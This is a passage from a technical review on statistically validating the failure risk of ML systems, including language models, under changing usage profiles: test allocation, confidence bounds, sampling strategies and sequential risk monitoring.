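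Since the shares add up to 1, the total is 2,996 tests, apart from rounding, however many classes there are. With 200 equally common classes, each needs 15 tests, or 3,000 in total, whereas the estimated-risk criterion required 199,600. For a single class, this is the rule that *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) takes from the car-safety standard ISO 21448. In that standard, the distance to drive without an incident is ln(1/α) divided by the acceptable number of incidents per kilometre. If one incident per million kilometres is acceptable, 95% confidence requires about three million kilometres without an incident.

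### Testing before or after a move

In the five-class example, a tenth of all use moved into class 3, which had six tests, and the bound rose from 0.001 to 0.040. Class 3 now makes up 10.2% of use and needs 306 tests, so another 300 failure-free tests there bring the bound back to 0.001. The other classes need no additional tests.

The operator could also run extra tests before release without knowing which class will grow, and Bishop and Povyakalo suggest several ways to do this. If no class's share of use is likely to exceed its share of the tests by more than Δp, N × Δp extra tests in every class are enough to preserve the bound. Here N is 3,000 and Δp is 0.1, which gives 300 extra tests per class. If only class 3 gets them, the bound becomes most sensitive to growth in class 1, which has 234 tests and 7.8% of use. If a tenth of all use moved there, the bound would be multiplied by 2.3,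 to 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0022, apparently by mistake, since they also give the factor as 2.3.) With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, or 1,500 in total, the bound stays at 0.001 whichever classes grow, as long as none gains more than a tenth of all use.

Setting a minimum number of tests per class requires fewer extra tests when many classes are very rare. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 50 such classes with at least five tests each. This adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a limit of 0.001. But five tests cover a class only until it reaches about 0.1% of use. Covering all 50 classes up to 1% of use each would take 46 tests per class, or 2,300 in total.

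An operator who knows almost nothing about the future profile can set a cap on each class's share of use. Suppose there are 200 classes and none will ever exceed 2% of use. At 95% confidence, each class then needs 60 tests, or 12,000 in total. Without a cap, each class needs the full 2,996 tests, or almost 600,000 in total. Each class then meets the limit by itself, so no mixture of these classes can break the bound.

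All of these calculations apply the original rule to the largest share that each class might reach, so the total is 2,996 times the sum of those shares. For two profiles, the sum is 1 + d, where d is the moved share. If the tests matched the old use and only just met the limit, a move therefore requires d × 2,996 additional tests. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, derives the same sum of largest shares for a related problem where one sampling plan must serve several target populations.

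If a change in use does happen, testing for it in advance takes no more tests in total than waiting for it. Waiting avoids testing for changes that never happen, but it leaves the bound too high from the time the use changes until the operator has noticed and finished testing. A planned expansion into a second city is a good case for testing first, provided the operator can forecast the new profile reasonably well.

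### Why the two criteria choose different classes

The three-class example had 1,278, 403 and 133 tests, chosen to bring the estimated risk down to 0.001 when the class shares were 90%, 9% and 1%. When the shares changed to 60%, 30% and 10%, the estimated risk almost doubled, to 0.00195, but the 95% bound rose only from 0.0021 to 0.0023.

The estimate sums contributions from every class, and those of the second and third classes grew a lot. The bound depends only on the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. Before the move, this was the first class, with 1,278 tests for 90% of use. Afterwards it was the third, with 133 tests for 10% of use, a similar ratio. The square-root rule had given the third class over four times as many tests as the confidence rule required for 1% of use, and these extra tests offset most of the change in use.

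The table shows how many additional tests each criterion requires to reach 0.001 under the new profile.

| Criterion | First class | Second class | Third class | Total | Estimated risk afterwards | 95% bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0 | 486 | 380 | 866 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |
| Confidence bound | 520 | 496 | 167 | 1,183 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The confidence rule adds the most tests, 520, to the first class, even though that class's share fell from 90% to 60%. The class was already short of tests before the move. Under the old profile, the rule would have required 2,697 tests there, 1,419 more than the class had. The move reduced that shortage to 520 and created smaller ones in other classes, and the total shortage fell from 1,419 to 1,183.

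An operator who had followed the confidence rule from the start would have had 2,697, 270 and 30 tests. After the move, the first class would need no more tests, and the other two would need 629 and 270 more. Haensel and colleagues' shortcut of adding no tests where the share of use fell is exactly right for this operator. But tests that match the use so closely leave little margin for a change in use. Before the additional tests, the bound would rise tenfold, to 0.010, because the third class would have only 30 tests for 10% of use.

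The criteria also lead to different allocations when only a few tests can be added. With 90 additional tests, the estimated risk falls most if all of them go into the third class. That would hardly change the 95% bound, because the second class is almost as short of tests and would become the worst class. Putting 66 tests in the second class and 24 in the third lowers the bound from 0.0023 to 0.0019.

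In the table, the tests chosen by the confidence rule also satisfy the estimated-risk criterion, but only because there are just three classes. With more classes, such as the 200 in the fleet simulation, the estimated risk is harder to lower than the confidence bound. A confidence bound is a better basis for promising to stay below a limit because its error probability does not depend on a prior or on how finely the demands are divided.

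### One test record for every profile

The confidence set behind the bound depends only on the tests, not on the shares p_i. If it contains the true failure probabilities, the bounds for all profiles are correct. The same failure-free tests therefore support bounds for all profiles, with an overall error probability of 5%.

With 300 extra tests in class 3, the five-class record gives a bound of 0.001 for both the old city and the new one. The bound is 0.002 for a customer who uses the vehicle only in class 5 and 0.013 for one who uses it only in class 1. All four bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The operator may even look at the test record before choosing where to send the vehicles.

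Hait proves a similar result for studies that calculate a separate confidence interval for each group. If every interval contains its group's true value, any weighted average of those values lies within the same weighted average of the limits, so considering more target populations requires no further correction. This approach also works when some tests fail, but dividing the 5% error probability among the groups makes it less precise. With the 3,000 original tests, the weighted average of separate 99% limits for the five classes is about 0.007 for the old profile, seven times the joint bound.

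The joint bound still assumes that the shares are known and that the failure probability within each class stays the same.

### Adding tests round after round

Operators may add tests many times during a system's life, and repeated checking normally weakens a statistical result. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) describe the problem of collecting data until a result looks significant. They cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

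Failure-free tests need no such correction. Suppose the operator runs tests in rounds and claims after each round that the failure probabilities lie in the current confidence set. The claim is false if the system had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests so far. That chance can only shrink as tests accumulate, so every claim is true until the first round, if any, in which it drops below 5%. The operator can make a false claim only if the system passes every test through that round, which has a probability below 5%. The probability that any of the claims is false is therefore also below 5%.

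This argument assumes that test outcomes do not influence which tests come next. Choosing tests from usage logs meets this assumption, because the usage profile does not depend on the test results. Hait shows that earlier results may also influence the choice of class, as long as the tester chooses before seeing the outcome of the test in question. A tester who notices a near miss in class 3 may therefore run more tests in that class.

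The reason is easiest to see by treating the tests as a series of bets, an approach that Ramdas and colleagues develop in general. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every test. If a test in class i fails, the gambler loses everything, and if it passes, the stake is multiplied by 1/(1 − q_i). The bet is fair because the expected stake stays the same whichever class the tester picks. *Ville's inequality*, the rule that limited false alarms in the shift detectors, gives the gambler at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a stake of 20. The stake passes 20 exactly when the product of the pass probabilities drops below 5%, which is when the operator's claim becomes false.

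A failure reduces the stake to zero and ends the claim. The operator cannot drop the failed test or simply continue testing. Suppose an operator plans 2,996 tests, sees one failure and extends the series to 4,744. If the operator had planned 4,744 tests, one failure would still have supported a limit of 0.001. But with the extension, a vehicle with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 can pass with either no failures in 2,996 tests or one in 4,744, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against such extensions for road tests.

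Repairing the system and restarting the tests gives a valid confidence bound for each new version separately, but not for a series of versions as a whole. If ten versions each have a failure probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one passes 2,996 tests without failure is 40%. A developer who makes small changes until a version passes can therefore end up with one that passed by chance.

*Sequential tests* are designed to continue after failures, with stopping rules that the tester fixes beforehand. The best known, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two assumed failure rates fit the results so far. Betschinske and colleagues note that it limits the chance of accepting an inadequate system only if both assumed rates are at least as strict as the requirement. They found that a published proposal for driver-assistance systems did not meet this condition.

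### When tests are not independent

All these calculations multiply the pass probabilities of separate tests, which is correct only if the tests are independent. If failures come in clusters, a bad system can pass a long series of tests much more easily. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. Besides the failure probability q, it has a probability g that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of passing N tests in a row is

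(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − g) q / (1 − q))^(N−1).

If g equals q, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^N. If q is 0.001 and g is 0.9, failures come in bursts that average ten tests. The system has a 74% chance of passing all 2,996 tests, compared with 5% under independence. The operator therefore needs about ten times as many tests for the same bound. If g is 1, either all the tests fail or none do, so passing a million tests gives no more evidence than passing one.

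When no test has failed, there are no failures to show how strongly they cluster, so the assessor has to use outside knowledge. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, which takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the assessor can justify. The assessor only has to state how likely the system is to meet a strict engineering goal, and how likely the tests are to be positively or negatively correlated. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the required limit that is compatible with these statements and the test results.

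In one example, the engineering goal is a failure probability of 0.00001 and the system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound is 0.000047. If the assessor believes there is a 0.35% chance of positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

A small doubt has such a large effect because the worst case combines it with perfect clustering. The bounds that Salako and Zhao report fit an assessor who is initially 70% sure that the system meets the goal. In the worst case, a good system has a failure probability of exactly 0.00001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests. Multiplying this by 70% gives a weight of 0.26. A bad system whose tests all pass or fail together has a weight of only 0.0035, but it almost always passes. The assessor's confidence in a low limit is therefore at most 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.0035),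 or 98.7%. This is just short of 99%, so a claim at 99% confidence requires a very high bound. At 95% confidence, the same doubt raises the bound only from 0.000031 to 0.000034.

With the same beliefs, more failure-free tests eventually lower the assessor's confidence in a limit of 0.0001, to 91% after 300,000 tests and below 1% after a million. A system with a failure probability of 0.00001 would almost certainly have failed by then, so the most plausible explanation is that something is wrong with the tests. They may all be easy, or the checking software may be missing failures. This explanation depends on the pessimistic assumption that the good system is no better than its goal. If the system could be free of faults, confidence would keep rising, to about 99.5% in this example. Salako and Zhao consider this possible for a simple reactor protection system, but not for autonomous vehicles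 that rely on machine learning.

A few failures can help in the long run because they rule out perfect clustering. If enough successful tests follow, confidence can approach certainty, but this takes many more tests and doesn't work if the assessor's initial belief in correlation was too strong. Belief in negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, has no noticeable effect on the results of failure-free testing.

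In this model, each outcome depends directly only on the one before it, and the strength of that dependence never changes. The model therefore cannot represent a vehicle that fails more often every winter, or tests that are affected by the same hidden simulator flaw but are not next to each other in the sequence.

Near-copies of a test can add little information, as repeated answers from a language model show. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same mathematics questions several times and recorded whether each answer matched one chosen from a pilot sample. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, n repetitions give as much information about the average over all questions as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers, which is never more than 1/ρ. They measured correlations of 0.435 and 0.480 on two sets of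 questions, so even unlimited repetitions of one question give only about as much information as two independent answers. For a fixed total number of answers, they recommend asking each question once.

The vehicle operator should likewise run each of the 167 additional tests in the third class on a separately chosen sharp turn, rather than take consecutive planning steps from a few turns. The operator can also check whether the checking software detects known failures in recordings. Both precautions give the assessor reason to start with a weaker belief in correlation, which further passes alone cannot do.

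## Choosing and weighting tests when failures are common

The allocation rules so far assume that every additional test passes. That is reasonable for a complete vehicle facing a rare hazard. But a classifier that misclassifies 5% of cats and 15% of dogs will fail about 93 of its next 1,000 tests on German pets.

Laplace's rule still applies. For a class with f failures in n tests, it gives

(1 + f) / (2 + n).

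A single failure can make hundreds more tests necessary. In the three-class example, 866 additional tests brought the estimated risk back down to 0.0010 after use shifted to 60%, 30% and 10%. If one of the 380 tests in the third class fails, the estimate for that class doubles from 1/515 to 2/515, and the overall estimate rises to 0.0012. Getting back below the limit then takes another 446 tests, all of which must pass. The square-root rule still finds the best allocation if p_i × (1 + f_i) replaces p_i, and it assigns 276 of these tests to the third class. If the true failure probability in that class is 2/515, the chance that all 276 pass is only about one in three.

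This plan doesn't work when failures are common. If the classifier fails on 15% of dog pictures, testing it on more of them only brings the estimate closer to 15%. Retraining may lower the failure rate, but it produces a different classifier that needs its own tests. The practical problem is then to measure the failure rate as precisely as possible with a limited number of tests.

### Choosing which inputs to label

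Operators usually have plenty of logged inputs but know the correct output for few of them. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to test a purchased MRI-reading model on its own patients' scans. The scans are easy to collect, but finding out whether a growth is malignant may take a biopsy.

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate q is to label a random sample of n inputs and compute the fraction that failed. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the samples the operator could have drawn equals q. Its typical error is √(q(1 − q)/n). The drawback is that when the model is accurate, most of the labels go to inputs it got right.

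*Stratified sampling* divides the logged inputs into classes, draws a random sample from each, and weights each class's failure rate by its share p_i. The estimate is unbiased however the operator divides the labels, provided that every class gets at least one. Its variance is the sum of p_i² q_i(1 − q_i)/n_i over the classes. One more label in class i reduces this by about p_i² q_i(1 − q_i)/n_i². As with the square-root rule, the best allocation makes these reductions equal, which gives

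n_i proportional to p_i × √(q_i(1 − q_i)).

Survey statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. The square root is the standard deviation of a single test result in the class. It is largest when half the tests fail and zero when all pass or all fail.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 inputs. The model is confident about 9,000 of them and gets 1% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 1,000 and gets 40% wrong, so the overall failure rate is 4.9%. With 200 labels, the rule gives 129 to the confident class and 71 to the unsure one. If 1 and 28 of these fail, the estimate is

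0.9 × 1/129 + 0.1 × 28/71 = 0.046.

The unweighted share of failures, 29 in 200, would have been about three times too high. The weighted estimate has a typical error of 1.0 percentage point. Random sampling would have a typical error of 1.5 points with 200 labels and would need about 490 labels to match the weighted estimate.

The operator doesn't know the q_i beforehand and has to guess them from earlier tests. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but not biased. But a class with no failures so far has an observed standard deviation of zero, so the rule would give it no further labels. Using Laplace's estimate for q_i avoids this.

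*Importance weighting* does not require classes. Each logged input has its own probability π of selection on each draw, which can, for example, be proportional to the model's uncertainty about that input. To correct for the unequal probabilities, each failure counts as 1/(Nπ) instead of 1, where N is the number of logged inputs. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws.

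Suppose every confident input in the same log has a doubt score of 0.05 and every unsure input has a score of 0.55. The unsure inputs then make up 55% of the draws. Each failure on an unsure input counts as 0.18, and each failure on a confident input counts as 2. If 200 draws include 44 failures on unsure inputs and one on a confident input, the estimate is (44 × 0.18 + 2)/200, or 5.0%.

This works badly if the model is overconfident. If the confident inputs have a score of 0.001, a failure among them counts as 56. About 97% of samples contain no such failure and give an estimate of around 4%, while the other 3% give an estimate above 30%. The average over all samples is still 4.9%, so the method is unbiased, but that is little help to an operator who draws only one sample.

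### How the allocation differs from failure-free testing

The table divides 1,000 tests among three classes that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of use.

| Aim | Rule | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated risk if all tests pass | 2 + n_i proportional to √p_i | 474 | 334 | 192 |
| Lowest confidence bound if all tests pass | n_i proportional to p_i | 600 | 300 | 100 |
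| Most precise estimate if the classes fail on 20%, 5% and 2% of demands | n_i proportional to p_i√(q_i(1 − q_i)) | 751 | 205 | 44 |
| Most precise estimate if the classes fail on 2%, 5% and 20% of demands | the same | 444 | 345 | 211 |

The failure-free rules use only the class shares, because without failures there is no evidence that one class is worse than another. Neyman allocation also gives more tests to classes whose results vary more. If every class fails equally often, Neyman allocation gives the same allocation as the confidence rule.

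An allocation that is ideal for one profile can be poor for the next. In the third row, the typical error is 7% of the estimated failure rate. If the shares of use change to 20%, 30% and 50%, the operator can update the estimate without labelling any more tests, but the typical error grows to 18% of the new rate because the estimate for half of all use now relies on 44 tests.

### From image classifiers to language models

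Li and colleagues first tried stratifying by the model's confidence. They gave 20% of the labels to the 80% of images with the highest confidence, 40% to the next 10% of images, and 40% to the last 10%. For three classifiers of handwritten digits, this took 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. They then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, such as 0 and 8, which produced classifiers that made errors with high confidence. For these classifiers, stratifying by confidence took about three to four times as many labels as random sampling.

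The allocation largely explains this result. If the failure rate is the same in every stratum, the variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling. Li and colleagues measured factors between 2.9 and 3.8. Confidence is therefore least useful after a change of use that the model handles badly, and the operator most needs a good estimate then.

*Cross-entropy sampling* selects a sample whose outputs from the network's last hidden layer resemble those of the whole log. It starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time, each time choosing the best of 300 random groups. In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering angles, it needed between 38% and 71% as many labels as random sampling. The argument that its estimate is unbiased depends on an exact match between the sample and the log, which the algorithm only approximates.

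A representative sample also gives developers few failures to learn from. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) addresses this with DeepEST, which searches for failures while estimating the failure rate. At each step, it has an 80% chance of using suspicious inputs it has already selected to choose the next one, and a 20% chance of choosing at random. An input is suspicious if the network's confidence in its answer is low or its response is very different from its responses to training data. The estimator then divides each new failure by its probability of selection.

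One of the digit classifiers used to test DeepEST misclassified 132 of 10,000 images. With 200 labels, DeepEST found 65 of these errors on average, while random sampling found fewer than three. The DeepEST abstract reports a 5- to 30-fold improvement, but the improvement was only 2.3-fold for a classifier with 100 categories. The version that used confidence alone found the most errors, but its estimates had 1.1 to 6.6 times the squared error of cross-entropy sampling. For the 100-category classifier, the cross-entropy estimates began to diverge between 200 and 800 labels, although Li and colleagues had reported a stable advantage up to 2,500 labels in their own experiments.

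*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering eight sampling methods, 11 networks and budgets of 50 to 800 labels in 33,000 runs. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, simple random sampling in 12, cross-entropy sampling in four and DeepEST in none. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, so an operator who only wants to know the failure rate loses little precision by using simple random sampling.

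The methods differed much more in how many failures they found. With 200 labels on digit classifiers, random sampling found about 15 errors, importance weighting by confidence found 70, and DeepEST found 81. Importance weighting gave the best compromise between precision and failures found. But a variant that applied the weights to whole strata occasionally produced very inaccurate estimates, because it gave a huge weight to errors the network had made with high confidence. This is the same problem as with the weight of 56 above.

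All these methods leave open when to label. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, start labelling with DeepEST only when an automatic checker's estimate of accuracy drops. In their test, they swapped the labels of 2 and 7 in the operational data, which lowered the true accuracy from 0.86 to 0.70. A checker that relied on the network and its training data still estimated 0.87 and did not trigger labelling. A second checker, which also used information about which digits could appear on each input form, estimated 0.68, and DeepEST then measured 0.71. An operator who labels only after an alarm therefore depends on knowledge from outside the network.

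Running a language model also takes a lot of compute. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) choose the inputs with a *surrogate*, a model that stands in for the target model being tested and takes less compute to run. The surrogate learns from examples in its prompt and doesn't need updating as labels arrive. They found that the surrogate can be smaller than the target, and that they can choose good inputs even without running the target on the candidates.

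That method was designed for classification. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adapted its importance weights to models that generate text answers, but they worked no better than random sampling. The surrogate's uncertainty was often low on inputs where the target's was high, so a few inputs got very large weights. Measuring uncertainty by the meaning of the answers instead of their wording didn't solve the problem.

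Liu and colleagues therefore went back to stratified sampling. They ask the surrogate each question ten times and group the questions by how much the answers differ. Questions with ten identical answers form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size. Each stratum receives labels in proportion to its size multiplied by (√(a(1 − a)) + 0.75), where a is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so the share of questions labelled differs between strata by a factor of at most 1.7. This limits both the damage a misleading surrogate can do and the possible gain. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling, and on average the method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

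*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) checked whether the findings from image classifiers also hold for language models that classify program code, for instance as vulnerable or safe. It compared 13 selection strategies on 17 models, and only some of the findings held. Selecting tests by the model's uncertainty worked well for finding failures early, while selecting them by its internal representations was more reliable for estimating accuracy. Results varied so much between tasks and models that an operator should try a strategy on already labelled data before relying on it.

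### Which methods give a bound

These selection methods produce estimates rather than upper bounds. Their developers judge them by the average squared error over many repetitions, which requires knowing the correct answer for every input in the pool. An operator has only one sample and lacks the correct answers for the rest of the pool. Berrada and colleagues show how to estimate the error from a single run, but this is also an estimate.

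Simple random sampling gives an exact confidence bound on the failure rate. If 10 of 200 labelled inputs fail, the 95% upper bound from the binomial distribution is 8.3%.

For the stratified sample with 1 failure in 129 and 28 in 71, the usual shortcut of adding 1.645 estimated standard errors to the estimate gives an upper bound of 6.1%. This relies on a normal approximation that is poor when a class has hardly any failures. There is a 27% chance that none of the 129 confident inputs fails. If that happens, the class adds nothing to the estimated standard error, and with 28 failures in the other class, the calculated upper bound is 4.9%, no higher than the true failure rate.

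A guaranteed bound needs an exact limit for each class. With an error probability of 2.5% per class, the limits are 4.2% and 52%, and their weighted average is 9.0%. In this example, stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate than random sampling but a slightly weaker guaranteed bound. As before, the operator can re-weight the limits for any new profile.

Importance weighting gives a guaranteed bound only if the weights have a known maximum. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a general result about averages of bounded quantities, then limits the error. With 200 draws, the bound is 17 percentage points above the estimate if the maximum weight is 2, but it is useless if the maximum is 56, because it exceeds 100%.

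Dong and colleagues combine the operational profile with evidence from small regions around individual inputs. They say their model can provide confidence bounds as well as averages, but the bounds depend on further assumptions about those regions.

### HIP-LLM: sharing evidence between classes of tasks

Separate limits become very loose when there are many classes with few tests each. HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability for large language models), a Bayesian method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, lets related classes share evidence. It produces degrees of belief rather than confidence bounds.

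HIP-LLM divides a language model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. In their experiments, coding consists of basic Python problems and data-science problems, and reasoning consists of the BoolQ and RACE-H questions. The success probabilities of the subdomains in one domain all come from the same beta distribution, which has a mean μ and a strength ν. If both were known, the estimated failure probability after f failures in n tests would be

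(f + (1 − μ)ν) / (n + ν).

The prior works like ν imaginary tests, of which a fraction 1 − μ failed. Laplace's rule is the special case with μ = ½ and ν = 2. HIP-LLM estimates μ and ν from the results in all the subdomains of a domain. Suppose a model has passed all 20 of its tests in one subdomain and ν is 20. If the model did well in the rest of the domain, μ might be 0.98, which gives an estimated failure probability of 1% for that subdomain. If it often failed there, μ might be 0.8 and the estimate 10%. Results in one domain do not affect the estimates for another, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that domains such as coding and law draw on largely separate skills.

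The assessor also needs prior beliefs about μ and ν. These priors have four parameters, and HIP-LLM accepts an interval for each instead of a single value. It calculates the result for many combinations of parameter values within the intervals and reports the lowest and highest results.

Assessors need to choose the intervals carefully. For an assessor who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest letting the first parameter of the prior for μ range from 8 to 18 and the second from 2 to 4. But a prior with parameters 8 and 4 has a mean of 0.67, so the set includes more pessimistic beliefs than the assessor expressed.

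A new profile changes only the weights. In the experiments, 14.9% of tasks are coding and 85.1% reasoning, which simply reflects the sizes of the test sets. With the published success rates and these weights, GPT-4o succeeds on 43% of coding tasks and 72% of reasoning tasks, or 68% overall. If coding grows to half of all tasks, its success rate falls to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from 81% to 68%. Neither calculation needs new tests, as long as the mix within each domain and the difficulty of its tasks stay the same. (The paper also reports an expected success rate of 0.80 to 0.87 on the next task for all four models it tested, which does not fit GPT-4o's published scores.)

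The interval from HIP-LLM can be much narrower than the real uncertainty. One version of the earlier simulation, with 1,900 tests and a true success rate of 0.586, used a wrong profile that followed the sizes of the test sets. The medians for the different priors ranged only from 0.571 to 0.575, which excluded the true rate, although the 90% interval from a simple Bayesian model, 0.555 to 0.592, contained it. The range of medians shows how much the choice of prior matters but omits the chance variation in the tests. HIP-LLM also calculates full distributions, and an assessor who wants a cautious degree of belief should use the most pessimistic one.

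### Three models, nine substances, ten runs

Tunctürk and colleagues apply HIP-LLM to the three models that read chemical hazard statements and vote. Each model read the saved web pages of nine substances ten times, and three of the 270 runs were lost to server errors. The table shows the results for the seven substances with several hazard statements.

| Model | Failures | Laplace's rule | Range across the priors |
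|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.014 | 0.0003 to 0.026 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.113 | 0.102 to 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.431 | 0.423 to 0.437 |

The prior hardly affects the estimate for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, because the model's 30 failures largely determine it. For GPT-5-mini, which never failed, the top of the range is almost 90 times the bottom.

The calculation counts a system failure if the voting software fails or at least two models fail. The range of 0.036 to 0.062 given earlier assumes a voter that fails once in 1,000 demands. Voting protects against the weakest model but is not clearly better than using the best one, GPT-5-mini, which alone has a range of 0.0005 to 0.036. If the voter fails on 5% of demands, the system's range rises to between 0.083 and 0.108, and the system is hardly better than Gemini-2.5-Flash alone.

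These figures assume that substances with a single hazard statement make up 20% of use. For that class, the system's failure probability ranges from 0.0010 to 0.0336, and for the other class from 0.0443 to 0.0691. If the share can be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.35, the extremes are

lowest: 0.35 × 0.0010 + 0.65 × 0.0443 = 0.029

highest: 0.05 × 0.0336 + 0.95 × 0.0691 = 0.067.

These extremes account for the increase in width from 0.026 to 0.038. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that limited evidence about the models contributes more to the width than uncertainty about the use does.

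Tunctürk and colleagues also warn that the ranges are probably too narrow, because ten runs on the same page are not ten independent demands. The effective number of tests lies between 9 and 267. Failures were concentrated in a few substances, with all seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's coming from one substance and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from three others. When they counted each substance as a single test, the range for the voting system widened to between 0.048 and 0.407, more than nine times as wide as the range that allowed for an uncertain profile but treated every run as independent.

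## Checking the limit with labelled data from operation

Class counts and old test records can mislead an operator when the demands within a class become harder or the correct answers change. An operator who later learns whether the system acted correctly can detect both changes without sorting demands into classes. A reviewer records a *loss* between 0 and 1 for each demand in a random sample from operation. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because the sample comes from actual use, its average loss estimates the risk under the current profile.

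### An alarm that compares two bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a monitor on this idea. Before release, the developers calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk from labelled test data. In operation, the monitor calculates a lower bound on the *running risk*, the average risk of all demands since monitoring began, and updates it after every label. It raises an alarm when

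lower bound on running risk > upper bound on risk before release + tolerance.

The tolerance is the increase in risk the operator is willing to ignore. An operator with a required limit can put UB on the right-hand side instead.

An ordinary confidence bound does not suit the left-hand side, because it is valid only for a number of labels chosen in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 series of 1,000 results and recalculated an ordinary lower bound with a nominal error rate of 10% after each result. Before long, the bound had been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the series. The monitor therefore needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds with a stated probability that all of them are correct. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on decision systems whose true outcomes arrive late, notes that such bounds remain valid under continuous monitoring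 and regardless of why monitoring stops. If the bound before release and the confidence sequence each have an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one of the simulations, with 1,000 labelled examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With the same 2.5-point margin and a tolerance of 5 points, a classifier with a measured error rate of 9.3% would trigger an alarm when the lower bound passed 16.8%.

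Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the monitor on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using images altered in several ways. They set the tolerance to 10 percentage points and ran each case 50 times. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although this arguably looks like the mildest alteration. An operator who went by appearance would therefore probably have misjudged which alterations were harmful.

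For a fixed limit, the bets of the earlier sections provide another test. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each label by

1 + λ × (loss − UB),

where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the limit is 10% and λ is 1. A failure multiplies the stake by 1.9 and a success multiplies it by 0.9. At a risk of exactly 10%, the stake stays the same on average, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, the alarm threshold. At a risk of 20%, it typically gets there after about 52 labels. The method does not require the demands to be independent, because each bet concerns the risk given everything that has happened so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas do assume independence, although they allow the risk to drift.

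### What silence means

Both tests control the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a real violation, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the risk is below the limit. Timans and colleagues state that their assurance does not cover systems that violate the limit.

The difference matters most for strict limits. Suppose the limit is failure on 0.1% of demands and a vehicle fails on 0.2%. Even with the best possible bet, the stake takes about 7,700 labels to reach 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability. An operator who has labelled 1,000 demands without an alarm has therefore learned very little, and with no labels the monitor would never raise an alarm.

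To show that the risk is acceptable, the operator has to reverse the rule and claim compliance only when

upper confidence sequence on running risk < UB.

The mistake that matters for safety is claiming that the running risk is below UB when it is not, and with a 95% confidence sequence the chance of ever making it is then at most 5%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives such a sequence that remains valid however the risk drifts. When the lower bound is below UB and the upper bound is above it, the labelled data don't show whether the risk is below UB, and treating this as compliance would repeat the original error.

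The labels must also cover all relevant demands. Some systems withhold an answer or hand over to a human when they are unsure, and the operator may then see outcomes only for the answers the system gave. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* proves that, in this case, no procedure that still gives answers can guarantee a risk limit against arbitrary shifts. The operator can find out how risky a new kind of input has become only if the system answers some of those inputs.

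Timans and colleagues also describe a reversed bet, which multiplies the stake by 1 + λ × (UB − loss). With the largest bet that cannot make the stake negative, one failure permanently reduces the stake to zero, so the method becomes the failure-free test described earlier. With a smaller bet, the stake stays above zero after a failure. For a limit of 0.0001, the stake reaches 20 after about 30,000 successes in a row with the largest bet. With half that bet, it takes about 60,000 successes, plus about 14,000 more for each failure. The operator must choose each bet before seeing the next label.

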